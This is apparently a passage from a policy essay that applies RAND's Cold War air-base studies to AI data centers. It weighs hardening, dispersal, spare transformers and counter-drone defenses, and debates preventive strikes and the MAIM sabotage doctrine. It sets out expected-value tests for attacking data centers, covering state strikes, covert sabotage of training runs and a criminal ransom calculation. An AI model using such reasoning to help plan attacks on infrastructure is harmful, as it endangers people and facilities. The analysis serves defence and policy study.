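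*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every half minute. Conventional training that could continue without the failed chips used 58 percent of its capacity for useful work. Training with eight independent groups used 88 percent, and the resulting model did about as well on standard tests. Scattered chip failures are not much like an attack on a campus, but the paper reports that training also continued after entire groups were lost. It also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

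These models are small by current standards. The main test used 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model learns from). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 3 × 10^22 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would be more than 3,000 times larger.

With an earlier version of the method, going from one site to eight also reduced quality as much as losing a third of the computing power would, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The newer tests showed little or no loss with eight groups, but nobody has published a comparable result for a leading model.

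The method also has two weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. If the central program runs at only one site, losing that site would stop the groups from combining their work, so the owner would need a backup at another site. And since every group holds the full model, a thief could steal it from any of eight regions if eight groups were spread across them.

So far, companies have spread training across sites mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single large campuses wherever they can get the power. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, by Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), recommends that governments prioritize geographic dispersion.

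### What accuracy did to shelters

Hardening was RAND's most productive measure in 1956 because the missiles were so inaccurate. In RAND's formula, a weapon has a 0.94 chance of destroying its target if its destruction radius is twice its CEP, the radius within which half the weapons are expected to land. To lower that chance to 0.16, a shelter has to cut the destruction radius to a quarter of its original size.

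That was feasible against a missile with a CEP of 2 nautical miles, since the shelter only had to withstand explosions more than 1 nautical mile away. If the CEP improves to half a nautical mile, the same shelter's probability of being destroyed returns to 0.94, and restoring the protection requires a shelter that withstands an explosion about 460 meters away. Against a guided weapon with a CEP of 10 meters, the shelter must withstand an explosion 5 meters away, which is practically a direct hit. A data center is also far larger than a bomber, so a weapon that accurate would rarely miss it.

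RAND's later work followed this change. Vick and Ashby, who reviewed 264 RAND reports on air bases from 1951 to 2020, describe a 1999 study by John Stillion and David Orletsky of the bases American aircraft had used in the 1991 Gulf War. The aircraft had stood close together in the open, safe from Iraq's few, inaccurate missiles. Stillion and Orletsky calculated that 30 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles, all satellite-guided and carrying bomblets, could give an attacker a 90 percent chance of destroying an aircraft parked this way. The attacker would no longer need nuclear weapons or a large air force.

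In June 2025 Ukraine showed that an attacker might not need missiles. It smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near several air bases, one in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The drones hit bombers parked in the open, including Tu-95s, a later version of the Bear that RAND had expected to attack SAC. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about half of those were destroyed.

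The bombers' distance from the border gave them little protection because the drones took off nearby. Bisnow, a property news service, thinks a ballistic missile barrage against American data centers is unlikely but warns that drones have made it easier to attack targets far from the front.

### Building against small warheads

The attack in Russia is also an argument for shelters. No building could survive inside the crater of a nuclear explosion, so RAND's shelters could reduce R but never to zero. But a strong enough wall can stop a small conventional warhead even on a direct hit, in which case R is zero and the weapon's accuracy no longer matters.

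Bowie (2002), in *The Anti-Access Threat and Theater Air Bases*, cites the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 as evidence of how much hardened shelters reduce losses. He also finds that closing a hardened air base for long takes many precision weapons, and that an unprotected base is much easier to close. According to Vick and Ashby, concrete shelters like those of the Cold War can protect fighters from small drones, mortars, bomblets and near misses by larger bombs, but not from an advanced cruise missile. Light, movable shelters are cheap and quick to put up, but they do little against a drone or a direct hit.

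Data center owners already defend their buildings against some attacks. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) describes blast-resistant windows, reinforced doors and vehicle barriers, which protect against car bombs and intruders. Stronger walls and roofs would also protect against small drones. The equipment outside is harder to enclose because cooling systems have to release heat into the air.

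Building underground would protect against more weapons but cost much more. A bunker builder told Jones that a new underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground, and takes more than three years to build. An existing bunker can be much cheaper; his firm priced one of 54,000 square feet at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. A bunker might make sense for backup weights or a few essential services, which need little space. The extra construction time alone would deter many developers of large training campuses.

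### Who may shoot down a drone

Counter-drone systems cost between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and the low millions, according to executives Forbes interviewed, a negligible amount compared with the cost of a large campus. But in the United States only certain government agencies may jam or intercept drones, so a private owner can buy a system to detect them but can't legally bring them down. Rules in the Middle East are more permissive.

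The Army was responsible for defending air bases against attack from the air, so RAND's studies for the Air Force usually left out air defenses. Vick and Ashby note that until fairly recently, RAND did not directly compare air defenses with shelters and other protection on the base. A data center company has the same incentive to consider only the measures it controls, even if a government air-defense unit would protect its site better.

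Some Gulf states already defend oil refineries and desalination plants against missiles, and Jones quotes a proposal to extend that protection to data centers. This favors building data centers near other sites worth defending, because each dispersed site would need its own defenses. Brookings also doubts that jamming and air defenses would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, much as R-290 doubted the Talos missile. Active defense is an inexpensive way to protect against one or two drones, but an owner shouldn't count on it against a determined government.

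### Spare transformers

RAND advised SAC to stock the parts that a blast was most likely to break, so that a damaged bomber would not sit idle for lack of a small part. For a data center, the most useful spares are probably transformers and cooling equipment, because losing either can stop many undamaged chips. FPRI mentions both in describing the American data center industry as exposed.

Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt campus includes $30 billion of computing hardware. If that hardware loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month wastes $500 million. In a hypothetical case where a $100 million set of spares shortens a long outage by a year, the spares save $6 billion, so they are worth buying if the chance of such an outage is above about 1.7 percent. Even if they cost five times as much, the threshold would be only about 8 percent, far below the figures for dispersal.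 Spares are also useful after storms and ordinary breakdowns.

Repairing a campus may also save its owner the wait for a new grid connection. Epoch AI reports that American utilities take more than 55 months to process requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more. Companies could share spares if they agreed on common designs, and they should store the spares away from the equipment those spares would replace.

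Spares don't help if the chips burn or if an enemy can strike the repaired site again. But slow repair makes a data center a more attractive target than a runway. A 2015 RAND study, which Vick and Ashby describe, estimated that 50 missiles could close the American air base on Guam to large aircraft for more than eight days, after which the attacker would have to keep firing to keep it closed. The Amazon sites in the Gulf, by contrast, were still out of service months after a few drones hit them.

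Vick and Ashby conclude that there is no simple or cheap way to defend an air base, and that no single measure is always the best value. They see renewed promise in dispersal, partly because it is quicker than building shelters and avoids heavy investment in bases that an air force may not need in the next war. Dispersal mostly loses these advantages for data centers, because a company can only disperse campuses it has yet to build, whereas an air force can move a squadron to existing airfields.

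### Is there a 5 percent program for data centers?

RAND's protective program would have cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense, a figure RAND derived from simulated attacks. John Bekisz of Guidepost Solutions, a consultant quoted by Forbes, says that advanced security can cost as much as 5 percent of a data center's construction, but he was describing what owners pay for security, and his firm sells advice on the subject. His percentage also excludes the chips. At a construction cost of $12 million per megawatt, security for a one-gigawatt site would cost up to $600 million, or 1.4 percent of the full $44 billion with chips included.

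Five percent of the full cost would be $2.2 billion. The published prices give a rough idea of what that could buy.

| Measure | Approximate cost | Share of a $44 billion campus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counter-drone system | Up to a few million dollars | About 0.01 percent |
| Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at a smaller site | $5 million to $20 million | Under 0.05 percent |
| One gigawatt's share of the fiber linking Epoch AI's 23 sites | $41 million | 0.1 percent |
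| Advanced security at 5 percent of construction | $600 million | 1.4 percent |
| Underground construction | Up to $12 billion | Up to 27 percent |

The last figure assumes that going underground doubles the entire cost of land, power and building. The true figure is probably lower, because electrical equipment should cost about the same above or below ground, but it would have to be more than four-fifths lower to fit within $2.2 billion.

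Everything else in the table would fit easily, with money left for spares and stronger walls. But no published study appears to estimate how much computing capacity these measures would preserve in a given attack, so there is no basis for choosing 5 percent over 1 or 10 percent.

Insurance also affects how much a company is willing to spend on protection. An insurance broker told Forbes that almost all data center policies exclude war damage. An owner who neglects protection therefore usually bears the loss. CSIS suggests that the US government could be a backup insurer. That would help companies rebuild, but it would give them less reason to pay for protection unless the government required some protection as a condition of coverage.

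## Does the surprise-attack argument carry over to AI?

The surprise-attack argument mostly does not carry over to AI. A Soviet attack that destroyed SAC's bombers on the ground would have destroyed the force that could retaliate. An attack on data centers would leave the victim's nuclear and conventional forces in place. A government might still attack a rival's AI computing to stop the rival from becoming much stronger, but protecting the target affects that motive differently.

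### What an attack on data centers leaves intact

Wohlstetter's argument had three premises: the force is exposed, a surprise attack can destroy most of it, and the surviving forces cannot retaliate on an unbearable scale. The first two may be true of the largest AI campuses. The third is false as long as the victim's nuclear forces can work without those campuses. If an attacker destroyed New Carlisle, American missile submarines would be as dangerous as before. In the strike-or-wait model, the attack does not reduce S, the loss from retaliation.

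Striking first would not protect the attacker's data centers either. If China destroyed an American campus, the United States could still attack Chinese ones with missiles or hackers. In Schelling's numerical example, each side got 0.5 for carrying out a surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one. If the victim can hit back just as hard, both figures become 0, and a calculating government does better to wait unless it is certain that the other side will attack.

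In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a spiral in which each country expects the other to attack its AI project and so attacks first. But destroying a rival's training site doesn't stop the rival from attacking yours, so attacking first lacks the advantage that drove the spiral in the 1950s.

AI might restore that advantage if it could disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this unlikely in his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, in an operation nobody could rehearse. If the attack had 1,000 independent steps, for example,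 each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 percent. The defender could lower that chance further by using decoys, moving weapons at random, or disconnecting their controls from outside networks. Goldstein and Salib are less sure, but they point out that nuclear weapons and their delivery systems can run on technology from the 1950s.

Some ways to protect nuclear forces from AI would make retaliation more certain but, like SAC's airborne alert, would raise the risk of an accident. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch and building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps canceling the launch.

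### When armed forces depend on the computing

The surprise-attack argument applies more directly to conventional forces that need AI to fight. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the U.S. military's growing reliance on AI. Palantir's Maven software combines military data to help find and strike targets, and it worked alongside Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. Maven had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025 and may now have about 50,000. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. Ferguson thinks press reports have almost certainly exaggerated AI's contribution in Iran, but he expects them to frighten America's adversaries anyway.

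A country planning to seize Taiwan might expect American forces to rely on AI to choose targets in the first days. Destroying the computers running that AI could slow the American response when speed matters most. This is close to the situation RAND analyzed, because the attack would reduce the victim's ability to fight back. But the attacker would target the sites running the military's models, which need not include the largest training campuses. Running trained models for military planners takes far less computing power than the United States has, so the armed forces could keep copies and reserve chips at several sites for a modest cost.

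AI-run cyber operations could create a similar dependence. A country that relies on AI to break into enemy networks, or to repair its own before an enemy breaks in, would lose some of that ability along with its chips. Ferguson suggests that China may consider acting before the United States can use its lead in this field. He cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic estimates that others will match the model within six to 18 months. Bombing the data centers where such a model runs would not reliably stop it, since its owner could start another copy elsewhere. Ferguson expects China's most obvious move to be against Taiwan, where it could gain control of the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips.

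### Attacking to stop a rival from getting ahead

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the most relevant way the AI race could cause a war. A state might attack because it expects AI to give a rival overwhelming power later, even if the rival has no plan to attack now. Such thinking has a precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not do so (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

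Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than what the technology can really do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make a preventive attack more or less likely. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, they find the odds highest if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last.

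Chinese leaders do not currently appear to hold all these beliefs. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then copy it. A government following that plan would want spies inside the data centers and would have little reason to destroy them.

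Americans have also discussed preventive action. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), an August report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises American policymakers to hold an exercise to work out when and how they would try to block a Chinese AGI project. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents and hazards, records that the proposal was widely criticized as reckless. But CNAS warns that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. If so, the danger that would justify a strike is smaller than the strongest predictions suggest.

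### A simple test for a preventive attack

Leaving aside a victim's forces that depend on the computing, an attack pays only if

(chance the rival gains a decisive lead) × (loss if it does) × (share of that danger the attack removes) > expected cost of the response

The product of the first two factors is the loss a government expects if it does not attack. The third is the fraction of that loss it can avoid by attacking. Suppose a government sees a 0.2 chance that its rival will gain a decisive lead, counts the loss as 100, and thinks an attack would remove 0.3 of the danger. The expected gain from attacking is 0.2 × 100 × 0.3, or 6. If the expected harm from the response is greater than 6, the government should not attack.

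Attacking computing differs most from attacking bombers in the third factor. An attack on an AI project removes the danger only if the attacker hits the sites that matter, the developer cannot resume the work elsewhere, and the delay lasts long enough for the attacker to catch up or negotiate. If each condition has a two-thirds chance of being met and the three are independent, the share of the danger removed is about 0.3. If each has only an even chance, the share falls to 0.125 and the gain to 2.5.

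Hidden sites make the first condition less likely to hold. A developer might run part of the project in a data center the attacker doesn't know about, or spread it across many ordinary ones. Backup copies of the weights make the second less likely, because a developer with a copy and enough chips can continue from where it stopped. Theft of the weights by a third country would have a similar effect, since the attacker would then face the same model somewhere else. Fast rebuilding makes the third less likely. If the rival restores its computing in a year and the attacker is two years behind, the attacker has only postponed the problem and may have to strike again.

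Theft can also remove the reason for an attack. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney point out that a country able to steal its rival's best model is less likely to fall decisively behind. But the thief would still need chips, and a country with far fewer of them might not keep up even with the same model.

The test depends on the chance of a decisive lead, which nobody can measure. Two governments looking at the same evidence could easily put it at 0.02 and 0.5. The test also leaves out the victim's response. A country that has lost its data centers to an attack might rebuild them in secret and have more reason to use the resulting AI against the attacker.

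### The nuclear forces behind the data centers

The expected loss from the response depends heavily on the chance of nuclear war. In the table, the attacking government is assumed to count nuclear war as a loss of 300, three times as bad as its rival's decisive lead. The table keeps the 0.2 and 100 from the example and leaves out all other losses. The shares are invented.

| Attack | Share of the danger removed | Gain | Chance of nuclear war that cancels the gain |
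|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covert sabotage of one training run | 0.05 | 1 | 0.3 percent |
| Strikes on a few large campuses | 0.3 | 6 | 2 percent |
| A campaign against most of the rival's AI sites | 0.8 | 16 | 5.3 percent |

A larger attack gains more but is also more likely to start a war. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces already do much to discourage a large attack, and he says much the same about China's. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, the campaign in the last row might itself be a nuclear war.

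Nuclear forces are much less useful against small attacks. Few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged cooling system, and the victim might not know who damaged it. Mueller notes, though, that attacks small enough to conceal are likely to achieve less.

A government can try to extend its nuclear protection by announcing how it would respond to an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their essay, calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", since it could protect a data center without changing the building. He considers the approach plausible but destabilizing. If an attack came anyway, the government would have to either back down, which would invite further attacks, or retaliate, which might start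 the war it wanted to avoid.

Threatening only the attacker's data centers may deter very little. A country that is losing the AI race might accept damage to its own program in exchange for damage to a rival's better one. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

### Why MAIM treats vulnerability as stabilizing

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction starts from the preventive motive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would wait while a rival built superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Other states would sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have reason not to start.

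In the proposed ladder of actions, states begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the model performs worse than expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, followed by physical attacks and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want states to discuss the steps in advance so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

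They also advise against protecting the largest projects. Building a project underground would take three to five times as long and could raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it. More fundamentally, they worry that a heavily protected project would look like an attempt at domination. They compare this restraint with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles.

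In the 1950s, RAND advised protecting the bombers, and Wohlstetter and Schelling thought both sides would be safer if both did so. Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, which rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. But the two positions can both be right, because a protected bomber force leaves a rival able to retaliate, whereas a protected AI project might eventually produce weapons or defenses that take that ability away. The ABM Treaty reflected the same distinction by keeping each country's cities open to retaliation while the missiles that would retaliate stayed in silos and submarines.

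Whether to protect a data center depends on what a rival fears it will produce. If Fearon is right that AI cannot overcome nuclear retaliation, even a heavily protected project is not a mortal threat, and protecting it mostly removes a temptation to attack. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, protection could make the rival more anxious to attack while it still can. The same campus might run hospital software, plan military operations and train a model that frightens another government, so a rival may not be able to tell which purpose the protection serves. Protecting nuclear forces against AI avoids much of this difficulty because it reduces what a country stands to lose from its rival's progress, and so its reason to attack.

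The disagreement also affects where to build. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war. Mueller lists building near cities as one way to make retaliation more believable, since an attack there would be more likely to escalate. Remote sites limit the harm from an attack but may also make an attacker more willing to strike.

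### Can states see the danger in time?

Sabotage can only deter a bid for dominance if other governments can recognize one, and Arnold doubts that they can. Governments that count chips and data centers may miss a better algorithm, as happened in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised American officials. The United States might also make the opposite mistake and conclude that China was close to superintelligence when it was buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service.

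RAND faced a similar problem with signs of a Soviet attack, but the Strategic Air Command could respond to weak evidence by calling in crews or launching bombers it could recall. A government with weak evidence about AI can spy harder or ask for an inspection, but it cannot undo the sabotage of a project.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics in AI Frontiers, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but blame the AI race itself. They argue that states would be just as suspicious without MAIM, which at least proposes inspections and regular talks. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would make governments more willing to open their data centers. A government that feared an attack might reasonably hide more.

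Even with good information, a country must decide what should trigger sabotage. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion," in which large numbers of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They add that the line need not be exact, since nobody knows exactly how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a country can stay well away from attacking a power grid, while an AI developer that hands a little more research to its models each month may cross the line in the ordinary course of business.

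There might also be too little time to act. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier point if waiting for a recursion proved too late. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven across fields. That would give governments more time but also weaken the case for sabotage, because no single project would bring total dominance.

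### Would the threat stop anyone?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises what may be the hardest objection to MAIM as a form of deterrence. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or continues and is attacked, but continuing gives it some chance of finishing first. Unless an attack would do it harm beyond the loss of the project, the country does better to continue.

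Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow a determined rival by forcing it to spend money on protection, and that early, limited sabotage would show how seriously other states took the matter. They also say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because it works by disabling a project in advance. These points support sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but they are weaker evidence that the rival would stop. The stronger measures that might make it stop are on the upper steps of the ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

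Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that events would unfold as MAIM describes. They also imply a 42 percent chance of a serious Chinese attack, and about a 17 percent chance of such an attack in which the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgments, and the second and third estimates depend on each other because, as he notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected a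 strong American response.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, both countries would gain most from cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible when the model includes shared dangers, such as the loss of control of AI or its spread to terrorists.

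Under Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", both countries would promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Because neither would fully trust the promise, he also wants the United States to disperse and harden its data centers and keep up in AI research. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War to argue for computing that can survive an attack and for better defenses against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy doesn't require the United States to win the race or slow it down. These proposals are closer to RAND's 1950s advice than MAIM is, though they also depend on rivals seeing the protection as defensive.

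### Attackers who do not care about a first strike

R-290 considered one enemy, a government planning to destroy SAC at the start of a nuclear war. Many potential attackers of a data center have no such plan and would find an exposed site attractive simply because it is valuable and easy to damage.

A state may attack to gain leverage, as Iran apparently did when it struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. It needs only to cause enough trouble that the owner or its government considers a concession, and a few days without banking services may be enough. The preventive test is irrelevant here because the attacker does not care whether the computing comes back in a year or whether the weights survive.

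Sabotage can also come from inside the country. Delaney suggests that a foreign government could secretly hire local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a site's connection to the grid. The attackers might not know who was paying them, which would make it harder for the victim to work out which government to threaten. Some opponents of AI have turned to violence on their own. Ferguson reports that activists threw Molotov cocktails and fired bullets at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mueller also mentions the possibility that AI companies could attack their rivals.

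Criminals may want only money. An idle one-gigawatt campus wastes about $16 million worth of hardware a day, which gives the owner a strong reason to pay an attacker who can keep it shut. A gang that spends $10,000 on a 1 percent chance of a $5 million ransom comes out ahead on average if it doesn't expect the police to catch it. If the attack were ten times less likely to succeed, the gang would lose money on average. Mueller warns that defenses may not discourage attackers who lose almost nothing when they fail, and in that case the value of the defenses lies in the attacks they stop.
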